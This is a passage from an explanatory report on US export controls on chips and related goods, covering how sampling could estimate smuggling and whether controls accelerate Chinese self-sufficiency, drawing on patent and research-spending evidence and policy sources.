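Customs officers could estimate the amount of smuggling by opening a small random sample of crates each year, in addition to those they suspect. Violations are rare, so the estimate would be imprecise. If officers found smuggled goods in two of 1,000 random crates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent. They would need a much larger sample, or several years of results, to detect a modest improvement.

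### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Even if a government could show it had stopped more shipments, it would still face ASML's objection that controls encourage China to make the goods itself. Liu and colleagues quote Rene Haas, head of the British chip designer Arm, warning that controls can force "other ecosystems to grow up". Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, defended the controls in 2024 by saying Chinese technology was still years behind.

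Liu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the objection. After the 2007 rule, affected Chinese companies increased their research spending by 49.1 percent relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications rose by 41.3 percent. Applications related to the restricted products rose by 65.1 percent, and those on other subjects by 41.6 percent. The companies were apparently changing their products or methods as well as trying to copy the restricted products.

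Among Chinese companies that had already sold the restricted kinds of goods to affected buyers, related patent applications more than quadrupled, while other patents did not increase significantly. Because the control restricted foreign sellers, these companies had customers who badly needed an alternative.

Patent applications, however, measure effort better than success, and a company can file several without producing a machine that works reliably in a factory. The comparison is also imperfect. US officials dropped the 18 codes partly because the goods had less military relevance or because China could buy them elsewhere, so companies using those goods might have developed differently anyway, although two other statistical methods supported the main findings. Finally, the 2007 rule covered fairly ordinary industrial goods, and developing substitutes for those may have been much easier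 than developing one for an EUV lithography machine.

Supporters of controls can also point out that China had already planned and funded an expansion of its chip production. Its Made in China 2025 plan aimed for domestic producers to supply 70 percent of the Chinese chip market by 2025. Bonnet and colleagues report that the main state chip fund allocated about $20 billion in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. According to one data provider, China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023. Plants that opened that year mostly resulted from earlier decisions, so the increase is weak evidence that the 2022 controls backfired. The increase also makes it hard to argue that those controls had crippled the industry as a whole.

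The objection is strongest against controls that governments expect to work indefinitely. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. A delay may still be useful, but its value depends on how the United States and its partners use the time.

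Better enforcement probably adds less to China's incentive to innovate than a new control does. Chinese companies already know that Washington can cut them off, so they have reason to invest in domestic chips even while smugglers supply them. Stopping the smugglers would send some customers to Huawei, but it would also deprive Chinese developers of processors they could use now.
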